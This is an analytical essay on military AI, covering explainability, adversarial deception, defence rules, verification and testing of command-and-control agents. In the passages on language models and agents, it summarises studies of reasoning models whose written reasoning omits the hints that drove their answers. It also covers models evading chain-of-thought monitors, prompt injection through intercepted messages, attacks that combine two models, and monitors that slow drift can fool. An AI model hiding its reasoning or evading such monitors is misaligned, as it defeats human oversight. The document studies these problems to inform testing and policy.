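People can trust a machine's advice too little or too much. Automation bias is the tendency to trust it too much. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues describe the two mistakes it causes. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice despite evidence against it, such as what they can see for themselves. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. The usual explanation is that people save mental effort when they can. People can also find a hard decision easier to live with when they share the blame with a machine.

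Explanations were supposed to reduce over-reliance on AI by helping people spot bad advice. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), the computer scientist Tim Miller reviews experiments and finds that explanations usually have little effect on decisions and sometimes increase over-reliance. Many people do not read them closely, and those who do can become overconfident even when the explanation contains no useful information. Making people commit to an answer before seeing the machine's advice slightly reduced over-reliance, but did not significantly improve their overall performance, and they disliked it.

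An explanation that makes people more trusting can improve their decisions in an ordinary test but worsen them under attack. In an invented example, an AI is right in 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases. Without explanations, people accept 90% of its correct advice and 70% of its wrong advice, so they get 72 + 6 = 78 cases right. With persuasive explanations, they accept all of the correct advice and 90% of the wrong advice, so they get 80 + 2 = 82 right. If an opponent deceives the AI so that it is right in only 40 cases, and people accept its advice at the same rates as before, they get 36 + 18 = 54 right without explanations and 40 + 6 = 46 with them. None of the experiments on human decisions described here included an opponent, so they would not have revealed this problem.

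People do not always over-rely on AI advice. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 Australian officer cadets short films of a person approaching a patrol and had them decide whether to shoot. Some films included labels like those of a recognition system, which could be right or wrong. The labels did not significantly influence the cadets' choices. However, the cadets could see for themselves whether the person was holding a rifle or a camera, and the researchers limit their conclusion to simple situations of that kind. An analyst cannot check a summary of thousands of messages at a glance, and people are most likely to need advice when they cannot easily check it.

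Miller proposes that the software list the evidence for and against an option the person suggests, instead of recommending an answer. If an analyst thinks a building is a headquarters, the software might list the vehicles outside as evidence for this and the lack of radio traffic as evidence against it. This should make it harder for the analyst to accept an answer without thinking. Miller recommends the approach for important, infrequent decisions that people have time to consider, which would rule out most targeting at the pace of the Iran campaign.

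### Reasons given by language models

Language models can generate fluent explanations of their answers, and many now write out reasoning before the answer. This is easier to read than a saliency map, but the reasoning is also generated text and may omit the factors that determined the answer.

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested this by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. When a hint changed the model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did so 25% of the time and that of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so detail did not indicate honesty.

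A false report planted by an enemy is also a kind of hint. If a model adopts the report's conclusion but gives other reasons for it, an analyst reading the explanation will not know which document to check.

The written reasoning can still be useful when a problem is too hard for the model to solve without it. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) found that models doing such tasks struggled to hide their intentions from a monitor that read every step, unless they had a lot of help. This suggests that monitoring could help catch a model pursuing a complicated plan, but leaving one depot out of a summary takes no complicated reasoning, so there may be nothing for the monitor to find. Both experiments used models that newer ones have since replaced, and neither involved intelligence work.

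### Whether armies should require explanations

Supporters of an explainability requirement argue from the laws of war, which oblige a commander to distinguish military targets from civilian ones and to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage. They say a commander who does not know why the software picked a building can't do this properly, and that if the building turns out to be a school, investigators can't tell what went wrong. Lindelauf and Meerveld (2025), who work on data science for the Dutch armed forces, argue in *Building Trust in Military AI Starts with Opening the Black Box* that defence organisations need to know what is happening inside the systems they buy. Suppliers often keep this secret to protect their business. Lindelauf and Meerveld suggest contracts that would let trusted government partners inspect such systems while keeping them closed to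 everyone else.

The argument is sound about the duties, but it is less clear that they require explaining how the model works. *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a paper on the transparency of military AI, notes that there are no clear guidelines on how well commanders must understand these systems. A commander judging whether a building is a headquarters needs the drone image, the intercepted message and the date of each. A good record of sources would probably do more for accountability than a saliency map. Lindelauf and Meerveld also concede that explanations of object detectors often get worse when the data change, as they do in war.

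Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, objects to explaining opaque models at all. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), Rudin points out that an explanation that matched a model in every case would be the model itself. Anything simpler must therefore be wrong some of the time, and the user can't tell when. In one example, a picture of a dog has almost identical saliency maps for the labels "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute". Rudin wants developers to build models whose calculations people can follow, and denies that this usually makes them less accurate. A short list of rules based on age, sex and past offences predicted reoffending about as well as a secret commercial system. For images, Rudin and colleagues have built networks that compare parts of a picture with parts of training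 pictures and add up the similarities.

This approach is the best way to avoid the misrepresentation that methods such as LIME can introduce, because there is no separate explanation to fake. It works less well for images than for rules, since a neural network still has to measure the similarities between images, and its measurements may not match a person's judgement. A readable model is also not necessarily robust. The weighted sum of 10,000 pixels described earlier is completely transparent, but an opponent could still hide a tank from it, and reading its weights would make the attack easier to compute.

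The philosopher Nathan Wood (2024) argues in *Explainable AI in the military domain* that explanations are mainly useful to the engineers who build and repair a system, and doubts that soldiers need them much. If a weapon operates without supervision, nobody is there to read them. If someone is supervising it, a short explanation may leave out the factor that matters, and a full one takes too long. In his view, soldiers need to know when the system works and when it doesn't, which they can learn by training with it, as a dog handler learns to read a dog. Wood also fears that explanations could make commanders think anyone can operate the system with little training.

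The evidence on human decisions mostly supports Wood's doubts. The Oregon team's routine is also closer to Wood's idea of getting to know a system than to reading a reason beside each answer. But experience with a system only prepares people for conditions like those they have already met, and an opponent tries to create different ones. People had played KataGo for years without discovering the ring attack. Soldiers who had learned to rely on a detector in training would have no better warning of a new disguise. If they knew what the model relied on, such as the forest around the launcher, they could at least anticipate where it might fail.

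Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, allow explanations a larger supporting role, because these can help a commander decide where and when to use a system. They argue that, by default, commanders should not use opaque systems. Commanders should consider using one only when they would otherwise lack the time and attention to make sound decisions, and when neither their staff nor a more predictable system can take over the work. That rule would prevent a lot of careless use. It also means commanders would turn to these systems when most overloaded, and so least able to notice an enemy deceiving the software.

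## Defence rules on robustness and explainability

In June 2018, after thousands of its employees protested, Google announced that it would leave Project Maven when its contract ended. Two months later the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, published advice for armed forces planning to use AI. *The Cautious Path to Strategic Advantage* (Eckersley, 2018) warned that opponents could easily fool machine-learning systems. It recommended that armed forces avoid any use in which an enemy could influence the input, directly or indirectly, until researchers understood the attacks better.

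Taken literally, this rules out most of the uses described so far, because a camera pointed at an enemy records whatever the enemy puts in front of it. Eckersley accepted this, and the paper recommends keeping AI out of target selection, fire control and most command and intelligence work, and using it for logistics, repairs and network defence. It also recommends research on robustness, with the results shared openly. DARPA later shared results openly from GARD but not from SABER.

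Eckersley thought that an attacker who had been able to inspect a model could very easily fool it with markings on an object, but RAND's printed patches later did almost nothing on a real Jeep. Eckersley's warning that models usually give no sign that an input is unfamiliar has held up better, since the Air Force's experimental target-recognition program had exactly this fault.

In September 2019 Jason Matheny, a former head of the US intelligence agencies' research organisation, told a conference that less than 1% of AI research money went on security against such attacks, and that developers had built many of their techniques "without intelligent adversaries in mind" (Strout, 2019, *The 3 major security threats to AI*). Matheny also said that an army should guard a trained model as closely as the most secret data used to train it, because an attacker can sometimes reconstruct that data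 from the model. An army can hardly follow this rule if its drones carry their models over enemy territory.

Matheny was then a member of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created in 2018. The commission's final report, in March 2021, warned that the threat was "not hypothetical" and that attacks were already affecting commercial systems. In *AI Security*, Siva Kumar and Anderson credit the commission with persuading Congress to pay for more work on testing military AI. They add that many agencies followed its advice to adopt AI, but very few invested in securing it.

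### What the rules require

The Pentagon adopted ethical principles for AI in February 2020. NATO included its own principles in an AI strategy in October 2021. Britain published a set in 2022, and its defence ministry put them into effect in November 2024 through a directive called JSP 936. The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, the US policy on autonomous weapons, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023.

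| Text | On deception | On explanation | Who has to show compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| US ethical principles | Tests of "safety, security, and effectiveness", with no mention of an opponent | Staff need "an appropriate understanding of the technology" | The service or agency that fields the system |
| NATO strategy | Protection from "interference, manipulation, or sabotage" | Systems must be "appropriately understandable and transparent" | Member states and NATO bodies |
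| Directive 3000.09 | Weapons must work "against adaptive adversaries" | Controls must be "readily understandable to trained operators" | The developer, in some cases to senior officials |
| British principles and JSP 936 | Systems must be "demonstrably reliable, robust and secure" | Systems must be "appropriately understood by relevant individuals" | The project team, overseen by a senior officer |

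Nobody has defined how much understanding is "appropriate", so a project could claim to comply by attaching a saliency map to each output or by sending its operators on a two-day course. A stricter rule might not have helped much, because explanations did little to improve people's decisions in most experiments.

The clauses on reliability have a more serious gap. The US principles call for testing within "explicit, well-defined uses", and NATO's wording is almost the same. This limit is sensible because engineers can't test a system for everything, but an opponent will look for conditions the definition left out. A truck detector could pass every test within its defined use and still miss a truck with stripes.

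Directive 3000.09 handles this better, because it requires tests to give confidence that a weapon will work against an enemy who adapts. The 2023 revision adds that such enemies will be taking "realistic and practicable countermeasures". The original, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), already contained this idea. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reported at the time that the directive listed coding errors, enemy cyber attacks, spoofing and decoys among the possible causes of failure. The Pentagon was therefore considering deception a year before Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples.

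But the directive covers less than people often assume. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention" by an operator. With some exceptions, senior officials must review such a weapon before development begins and again before units receive it. A weapon that attacks only targets an operator has selected, as the Hornet reportedly does, must pass the tests but needs no senior review. Maven helps to find targets but is not a weapon, so the directive does not apply to it.

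Michael Horowitz, the official who presented the revision, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" and that the revision was not a major change (Breaking Defense, 2023). The revision mostly improved the procedure. Emmons (2023) notes in *Defense Department Updates Autonomous Weapons Systems Directive* that it set up a working group on autonomous weapons. Paul Scharre, an expert on these weapons, told Breaking Defense that developers had not known whom to approach for a review, and that the Pentagon was now creating "the mechanics" for one.

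None of these texts is a law, but Directive 3000.09 and JSP 936 bind people who work for the two ministries, much as orders do. NATO's principles are a political commitment that each member applies in its own way. The alliance kept them when it revised its strategy in 2024. Britain does not appear to have withdrawn JSP 936.

The US ethical principles are department policy, and a 2022 plan turned them into 64 tasks. *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, still describes them as the basis of the department's approach. According to the audit, a central office gives guidance while the services and agencies carry out the work. The organisations that want a system are therefore largely responsible for showing that it complies.

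The US principles also require that people can switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. *Navigating cyber vulnerabilities in AI-enabled military systems* (Saltini, 2024) calls on states to measure how an attack on an AI component would affect the military system around it, and to keep the ability to return to manual control. This is good advice, but it gets harder to follow every year. If Maven lets a small team do the work of thousands, an army that switches it off will not have enough staff to do that work manually.

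### The Red Cross, China and Russia

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, wants a treaty on autonomous weapons. In May 2021 it recommended that states ban those whose effects "cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained". It also wants a ban on those that target people, and limits on where, for how long and against which targets other autonomous weapons may operate. States do not have to follow these recommendations.

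The Red Cross makes the strictest demand for explanation described here, but the demand concerns what a weapon will do, not the calculations inside a model. For a missile that homes in on radar transmitters, a commander might meet it by finding out what else in the area transmits, without an explanation of the software. The demand is harder to meet for weapons that use image detectors, because an enemy can use paint to make their effects unpredictable after testing has finished.

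In a December 2021 position paper, China's government called on states to make AI safer, more reliable and more controllable, to keep weapons under human control, and to ensure that people can suspend them at any time. The paper does not describe any tests or name anyone to judge the results. Russia has argued in UN talks that existing law is enough and has resisted binding new rules. Neither country appears to have published anything as detailed as JSP 936, so outsiders can't tell whether or how either country's forces test their models' resistance to deception.

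### The American turn to speed

In May 2025 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered a staff cut from 94 to 46 at the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. Congress created the office in 1983 to check independently whether new weapons work in realistic conditions. Hegseth argued that some of its work was redundant and went beyond what the law required, and he expected the cut to save more than $300 million a year.

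In August 2025 the department also moved its chief digital and AI officer, who oversees responsible AI. This officer had reported directly to the deputy secretary and now reports to the under secretary for research and engineering. Five months later, Hegseth put the same under secretary in charge of a board that can waive rules that slow AI down.

The Barrier Removal Board was part of the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued in January. The board meets monthly and can waive any requirement that is not in a statute. In the strategy, Hegseth describes military AI as a race and writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The strategy lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" to eliminate, along with rules on contracts and hiring. It also directs the department to arrange with suppliers to deploy their latest models within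 30 days of public release.

The board could in theory waive parts of the ethical principles, the 2022 plan and Directive 3000.09, because all three are policies. The directive already allowed the deputy secretary to waive its senior review when the military need was urgent. The board cannot waive an act of Congress, such as the law that requires major weapons programmes to complete operational testing before full production. It does not appear to have published a list of its waivers.

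The case for speed is serious, because soldiers can die for lack of a tool still in testing as well as from one that fails. In Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth calls barriers in testing and contracting "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". Emil Michael, the under secretary who runs the board, said "speed defines victory in the AI era", according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document*.

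The strategy also calls for units to try AI in the field and report back within days, so that developers can send out updates "faster than the enemy can adapt". The disguises used in Ukraine support this argument, since slow retraining leaves the advantage with the side that changes its paint to deceive the AI.

The 30-day rule does much less to help. It concerns commercial models such as ChatGPT and Grok, not detectors that need labelled pictures of a new disguise. The 30 days start when a model becomes public, so an enemy may have up to a month to practise attacks on it before American troops receive it. Thirty days is also very little time for testing, given that a single SABER exercise, on one kind of vehicle, lasts nine months.

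Hegseth gives no figures for the two risks, but an invented example shows how the comparison depends on the quality of the testing. Suppose a new model would find five more enemy vehicles a day than the old one, so 60 days of testing would leave 300 vehicles unfound. Suppose there is also a 10% chance that the new model has a weakness that the enemy would exploit to hide 40 vehicles a day for 100 days before anyone noticed. The expected loss from fielding it untested is 0.1 × 4,000 = 400 vehicles, so the test is worth the delay only if it would catch the weakness more than three times out of four. A department that halves its testing office therefore strengthens its own case for skipping the test, because its testers become less likely to catch the weakness.

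### Assurance in the presidential memorandum

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which replaced a memorandum from the Biden administration. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the new memorandum as a decisive shift from "cautious governance first" to fast adoption first. The memorandum still makes assurance one of its four pillars, alongside adoption, adaptation and accountability. It requires all AI that the national security agencies adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable".

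The memorandum defines robustness as the ability to maintain a level of performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". This wording fills the gap in the 2020 principles, which covered only defined uses. But it does not specify the level of performance, so a system that got much worse at finding disguised trucks might still count as robust.

Neither the memorandum nor the January strategy, however, contains a general requirement for explainability, meaning that people understand how a system reaches its outputs. The closest the memorandum comes is controllability, the ability to monitor and correct what a system does, which is possible without knowing why the system does it. The 2020 principle about understanding the technology formally remains, but the strategy requires officials to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the new priorities.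 Its section headed "responsible AI" calls for models without ideological "tuning" or suppliers' limits on lawful military use.

Much of the assurance pillar is about suppliers. Agencies must use contracts or other means to prevent any company or adversary from disabling a system, or materially changing it without the government's approval. Michael raised this worry about Anthropic. The requirement would also apply to a planted backdoor, if anyone could detect it.

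Kane and Chaudhry agree with removing many of the old barriers, but object that the memorandum neither names an office responsible for assurance nor directs any money to it. Their claim about the office is too strong. The memorandum gives the defence secretary, the director of national intelligence and the head of the National Security Agency (NSA) 120 days to write a joint strategy for AI assurance. The defence secretary, acting through the NSA, and the intelligence director must also submit standard methods for testing AI. But because this work is divided, no single official is answerable for it.

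Kane and Chaudhry are right about the funding. The memorandum directs agencies to prioritise robustness research and proposes a test range for national security AI, but it takes effect only as far as Congress funds it. They also blame the memorandum for the 30-day rule, but that rule comes from the January strategy.

Their best argument is that skipping tests will slow adoption. If a model reaches units before anyone has found out how it fails, operators will learn to distrust it and work around it. The Pentagon used much the same reasoning in 2022, when it presented responsible AI as a way to overcome hesitation and adopt AI faster. Hegseth's strategy also aims for faster adoption, so the disagreement is over whether distrust or paperwork is the bigger obstacle. Maven's use has grown so quickly that distrust does not seem to be holding many people back, which weakens the argument about adoption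 but makes the lack of testing more worrying.

The memorandum also ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September. *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) suggested that the update could radically change the American approach to AI in war. In July, with the update still pending, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argued for updating the directive's definitions without replacing them. The department does not appear to have published a new version, so the 2023 text remains the latest public one. Its requirement that systems work against adaptive adversaries is the wording to watch, since no other American rule described here states this as plainly.

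### Congress, contracts and the auditors

Congress can set requirements that the Barrier Removal Board cannot waive. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, directs the department to write an AI security policy that covers threats such as prompt injection and tampering with models. It also orders the department to form a team to develop a common way of assessing models.

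Contracts could bind suppliers too, and Crowell & Moring expect the memorandum's pillars to become contract requirements. The department's October guidance for its buyers, however, was meant to support Trump's directives on "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality", according to Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*. The January strategy had already made a model's objectivity a primary criterion for buying it, with 90 days to produce benchmarks. It set no such criterion for resistance to deception, so a model that passes a test for political slant could still obey an instruction hidden in an intercepted message.

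Few people are available to check that projects follow the older rules. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office overseeing responsible AI had filled only three of its ten posts for this work in February 2026. The department counted 378 uses of AI that month, or 126 per staff member. Even with all ten posts filled, each person would have about 38, so the office would still depend on the services to check most systems themselves. GAO recommended that the department address the staff shortage and decide how often its forum for resolving problems with responsible AI should meet.

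Officials acknowledged that projects do not always closely follow the department's guidelines, according to *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026), which draws on the same audit. The projects the auditors surveyed included weapons meant to recognise targets and defeat camouflage, and an enemy has good reason to try to deceive such weapons.

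## Testing AI before it is fielded

If a target-recognition system correctly labels 3,000 pictures drawn at random from the kind it will process in service, testers can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about one such picture in a thousand. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 0.05 and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

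To support a stronger claim, such as a rate of one failure in a million, testers need three million trials without a failure. A single failure raises the number of trials needed to support the original 0.1% from 3,000 to about 4,740. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) mentions that engineers had tested a collision-avoidance system for aircraft in 1.5 million simulated encounters. With no failures, that many trials would support a rate of two in a million, but they could not prove that a neural network doing the same job had no faults.

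### Why the figure collapses against an opponent

The rule of three holds only if inputs in service are drawn in the same way as the test inputs, but an opponent can choose them. Suppose a detector fails on one picture in a billion. Testers who try 3,000 random pictures have about a three-in-a-million chance of finding a failure, so they will almost certainly find none, and their upper bound of 0.1% on the failure rate will be correct. If an opponent finds one failing picture and can recreate it in front of the camera, the detector will fail whenever the opponent likes. Its failure rate in service could approach 100% without any change to the detector.

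More random testing is a poor way to find rare failures. Testers would need about three billion pictures for a 95% chance of finding a one-in-a-billion failure, which would take about 35 days at 1,000 pictures a second. An opponent with a copy of the model can find a failure far faster by using the model's gradient to guide the search. The Go program KataGo played tens of millions of games against itself, but these did not expose its weakness to the ring attack.

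A red team searches for failures as an enemy would, so it is far more likely to find them. If 3,000 of its attacks fail, testers can conclude that those attackers did not succeed with the time and access they had, but they can't use the rule of three to put the enemy's chance of success below 0.1%, because the red team's attempts are not a random sample of the enemy's. Several defences against prompt injection looked just as strong until researchers adapted their attacks.

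### Proofs about small networks

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a program has a stated property for every input in a stated range, including inputs nobody has tested.

Many neural networks consist of simple units that compute a weighted sum and output it if it is positive, or zero if it is not. Once a verifier fixes which units are on (giving a positive output) and which are off, the network's arithmetic is linear, and a standard method called simplex can determine whether any input in a given range leads to a forbidden output. But a network with 300 units has 2³⁰⁰ combinations of on and off, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is too many to check one by one.

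Reluplex, Katz and colleagues' program, avoids most of these cases. It searches for an input that would violate the property, and if it rules out every possible violation, the property holds. During the search, it lets units temporarily break their on-or-off rule and repairs them one at a time. It splits a unit into its two cases only after having to repair it five times. It also works out limits on each unit's value, which often show whether the unit is on or off. In a network that computes max(0, x) − max(0, −x), for example, the second unit is off for every x between 0 and 1, so no split is needed. The output there is x, which can't exceed 1. In larger networks, splitting about 10% of the units was often enough to determine the state of all the others.

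Katz and colleagues tried this on 45 networks built for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Engineers were considering the networks as a replacement for a table that took up more than two gigabytes of memory. Each network has 300 units and takes five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading and both aircraft's speeds. It scores five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn left or right.

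The researchers proved that none of the 42 networks they checked would advise "clear of conflict" within a defined range of situations with the other aircraft straight ahead. They also proved a property concerning distant, slow aircraft for 41 networks, which took about 110 hours of computing, and ran out of time on four. In one case Reluplex found an input on which a network gave advice that the original table did not allow. Signs of this fault had already appeared in simulations, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

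These results are far stronger than any number of clean trials, but they cover only the network. Katz and colleagues did not prove that an aircraft following the advice would avoid a collision. Their program also used rounded arithmetic, so they could not fully guarantee its proofs. Someone also has to express the property as limits on numbers. "Near and approaching from the left" translates into a range of distances and angles, but nobody can write down every arrangement of pixels that shows a truck under paint or netting. For image networks, verifiers mostly prove resistance to small changes in one given picture, so their proofs have the same limits as certified robustness.

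Verification has become much faster since 2017. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that three programs solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems within a limit of 116 seconds per problem. They proved that the property held in 139 problems and found counterexamples in the other 47.

Larger networks are still difficult to verify. α,β-CROWN, the program that won the competition, solved 129 of 200 problems on image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million weights, after the organisers of that test had removed easy cases. Designers had shrunk the competition's vision transformers to only 68,000 to 76,000 weights to make verification possible, and these networks labelled only about 60% of tiny photographs correctly. A language model with 13 billion weights, much smaller than the ones the Pentagon uses, is about 170,000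 times as large as the largest of these transformers. The competition also included a much smaller version of an object detector, which processed images of 52 × 52 pixels.

Verifiers can also produce wrong results. In one test of 50 false properties with hidden counterexamples, one program reported proofs for 12 and another for 18, while α,β-CROWN, whose developers had designed the test, found all 50 counterexamples. On the 200 image problems, NNV reported 190 proofs and α,β-CROWN reported 29 counterexamples, so their results conflicted on at least 19 problems. Because of rounding, some counterexamples worked on one computer but not on another. An army that relies on a proof therefore has to test the program that produced it.

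VNN-COMP's *7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition* (2026) was scheduled for July in Lisbon, but no report of its results appears to be public. A related contest, described by Sasaki (2026), covers the step that the ACAS Xu proofs left out. It treats a network and the machine it controls as one loop, in which each output changes the next input. In 2026, four programs competed on 12 problems.

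### A review of 240 testing practices

AI agents are much harder to test than a network that turns five numbers into advice, because an agent that chooses its own sources and tools has no fixed list of inputs to sample or limit. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) examined what this means for armed forces that want agents to help commanders direct their units. They wrote the paper two months after the Pentagon announced Agent Network with a promise of "rigorous testing".

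The researchers extracted 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mainly from the American and British militaries and NATO. They counted a practice only if its description included what the testers examined, at what stage and against what criterion. They then identified what must be true of a system for each method to work. They sorted the resulting eight assumptions into four groups and compared them with seven properties of agents, such as memory that persists between sessions.

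| Group | What testers assume | Why an agent may be different |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | They can define the system's actions, inputs and connections in advance | It devises its own plans, chooses its own sources and may gain new tools |
| Stability | Repeated runs are comparable, old results still apply and the goal stays fixed | Small differences grow from step to step, memory builds up and priorities shift |
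| Composition | Tests of the parts are a good guide to the whole | One agent's text becomes another agent's input |
| Supervision | An operator understands the system and has time to intervene | It changes, delegates work and acts faster than people can follow |

The evidence for these problems is uneven. On composition, Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker got unsafe results 43% of the time by combining two models, each of which complied less than 3% of the time when attacked alone. Testing each model separately would have missed this. But Richard and colleagues tested no military agent, and they inferred most of the problems by comparing descriptions of test methods with descriptions of agents. They relied on only public documents and about a dozen interviews with people they knew, and they acknowledge that classified programmes may already have solutions.

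### A map handed from one watch to the next

In one of the review's five scenarios, an agent maintains a shared map of ships and aircraft for a group of warships. It combines radar, aircraft reports, submarine sonar and information from allies. It chooses which of these sources to query based on its estimate of where the map has gaps, and it continues to update the map when one officer relieves another.

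Suppose testers want to know whether fog affects the accuracy of the agent's map. They run 50 exercises in clear weather and 50 in fog, and the map is equally accurate in both. But in fog the agent stopped querying the aircraft and relied on allied reports instead. Because its sources changed along with the weather, the testers can't tell whether the agent handles fog well or the allied reports in those exercises happened to be good. The result would be very different if an enemy jammed or faked such reports. Richard and colleagues add that the agent is partly assessing its own work, since it both decides where the map is incomplete and fills the gaps.

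The handover creates another problem when the agent passes on its own inferences along with what the sensors detected, without marking the difference. For example, at three in the morning the agent detects a slow radar contact near a fishing ground and infers that it is a fishing boat. An hour later a new officer takes over and sees the contact marked on the map as a fishing boat. The officer has little reason to check it again, even if the boat is carrying explosives. The inference also stays in the agent's memory, where it can influence which sensors the agent queries for the rest of the night.

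The agent's behaviour now depends on weeks of memory that no tester saw, though the navy's records still list the version that passed its tests. The usual rules on retesting after a change do not apply, because nobody has installed new software. Resetting the memory at every handover would restore the tested system but would also remove the continuity that made the agent useful.

Memory also makes the rule of three less reliable. Suppose testers run 3,000 trials in 30 batches, and all the trials in a batch start from the same memory. In the worst case, the memory alone determines whether the agent fails, so every trial in a batch has the same result. The 3,000 trials then count as only 30 independent ones. If the agent never fails, the testers can conclude only that its failure rate is below 9.5%, rather than below 0.1%.

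### The argument between the test and the field

Richard and colleagues organise their findings around the assurance case, a structured justification for putting a system into service. It consists of claims about the system, evidence for them and an argument that connects the two. For the warships, the claim might be that the map will be accurate enough to warn of an attack, and the evidence might be 100 exercises in which it was. The argument would have to explain why exercises with a new memory and cooperative sources are good evidence of how accurate the map will be in the third week of a war.

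The review's conclusion about agents is that "the argument is the weak link". A test report can be accurate and meet every procurement requirement without justifying confidence in the system the navy deploys. More test results may not help, because if the exercises differ from war in a way that matters, repeating them will not remove the difference. The Air Force's experimental target-recognition program ran into this problem when testers switched to another sensor.

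However, the researchers go too far when they write that the problem affects the argument and not the evidence itself, because their own examples include poor evidence. They report that in seven of ten recent designs for coordinating several agents, the claimed effect was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. Many developers also use a language model to judge whether an agent behaved correctly. In one study, altering the agent's written reasoning while leaving its actions unchanged raised the judges' rate of false positives by up to 90%. A better argument cannot make up for a test that relies on such unreliable judgements. The researchers recommend using these judges to explore and sort results, not to certify a system.

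### Claims that testers could support

The review concludes that public evidence can't support a broad claim such as "this agent is safe for command". It proposes ten narrower claims instead, most of which depend on methods that are not yet mature.

The simplest way to narrow a claim is to limit the mission. Testers might vouch for an agent that maintains a map of surface ships in one area, from four named sources, and only advises. Developers of self-driving cars similarly define the roads, weather and speeds for which they have designed a car. But Richard and colleagues acknowledge that it is much harder to define a battlefield this way. Unlike the weather, an enemy who learns the limits of the approved conditions will try to fight outside them.

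Software can also enforce limits while the agent runs. A separate program checks each action before it happens and blocks any that break a rule, such as an order sent without a commander's authorisation. Engineers can test or even prove properties of this checker, because it is far simpler than the agent.

Such rules work best for actions that are easy to name. In another of the review's scenarios, an agent proposes moving two units. One is a maintenance unit changing its support area. The other is protecting the main attacking force and would leave an hour before the attack. Both actions are "reassign a unit", so a rule based on the type of action would treat them alike. A rule that allowed the harmless move and blocked the dangerous one would have to take the plan of attack into account.

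The researchers also want testers to measure how much an agent's behaviour varies. Testers would run the same task many times with the same model, tools and starting memory, and record each step as well as the final answer. An average success rate can hide where an agent fails. Across ten tasks, an agent that succeeds in 90% of runs might fail occasionally on every task, or fail every run of one task and none of the others. An opponent would prefer the second agent because its failure is predictable. Recording the steps can also reveal when an agent reached a good answer through an unsafe action or by luck.

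Finally, the test evidence for an agent should expire. When approving the agent, the responsible authority would state which events end the approval, such as a new model, an added tool or a measured change in behaviour. One way to detect a change in behaviour is to keep an unmodified copy of the agent that passed the tests, give it a sample of the live inputs, and compare its decisions with those of the agent in service.

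Monitoring can also be deceived. Some monitors update their baseline for normal behaviour to avoid false alarms. If an agent's behaviour worsens slowly, such a monitor may come to treat the worse behaviour as normal, and an opponent could exploit this by gradually increasing the misleading reports it feeds the agent. Richard and colleagues recommend pairing these monitors with a fixed reference and keeping the alarm thresholds secret. Comparing the agent with a frozen copy can also fail, because if a new disguise deceives both in the same way, their decisions will still agree.

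How often an army can renew its evidence depends on the kind of test. If a simulated task takes ten minutes, 3,000 runs take about 500 hours, or two days on ten computers. That would fit within the 30 days that the Pentagon allows for deploying a new commercial model. If each run is a four-hour watch with real officers, 3,000 runs take 12,000 hours, or 500 days of continuous testing. Expiry dates are therefore practical for tests that computers can run alone, but far less so for tests that involve people.

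### Supervision without a test

The review identifies supervision as one of the four groups of assumptions but does not assess whether anyone can test it. Richard and colleagues explain that this would require experiments on people, which were outside the material they reviewed. They also argue that nobody can judge whether an officer trusts an agent too much or too little until there is a stable measure of how well the agent performs. Both reasons are fair, but the safeguard the Pentagon relies on most is left unassessed, and the researchers call this the largest remaining gap.

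An approval rate doesn't show whether operators catch an AI agent's errors. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 20 are wrong, and its operators approve 980. The approval rate is 98% whether they rejected exactly the 20 wrong ones or approved nearly everything out of habit and rejected 20 at random. In the second case they probably caught none of the errors, since the expected number is 0.4. The review suggests recording what operators reject and why. Testers would learn more by planting recommendations they know to be wrong, at the pace and workload of a real operation, and counting how many the operators catch.

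### What the National Academies found in 2023

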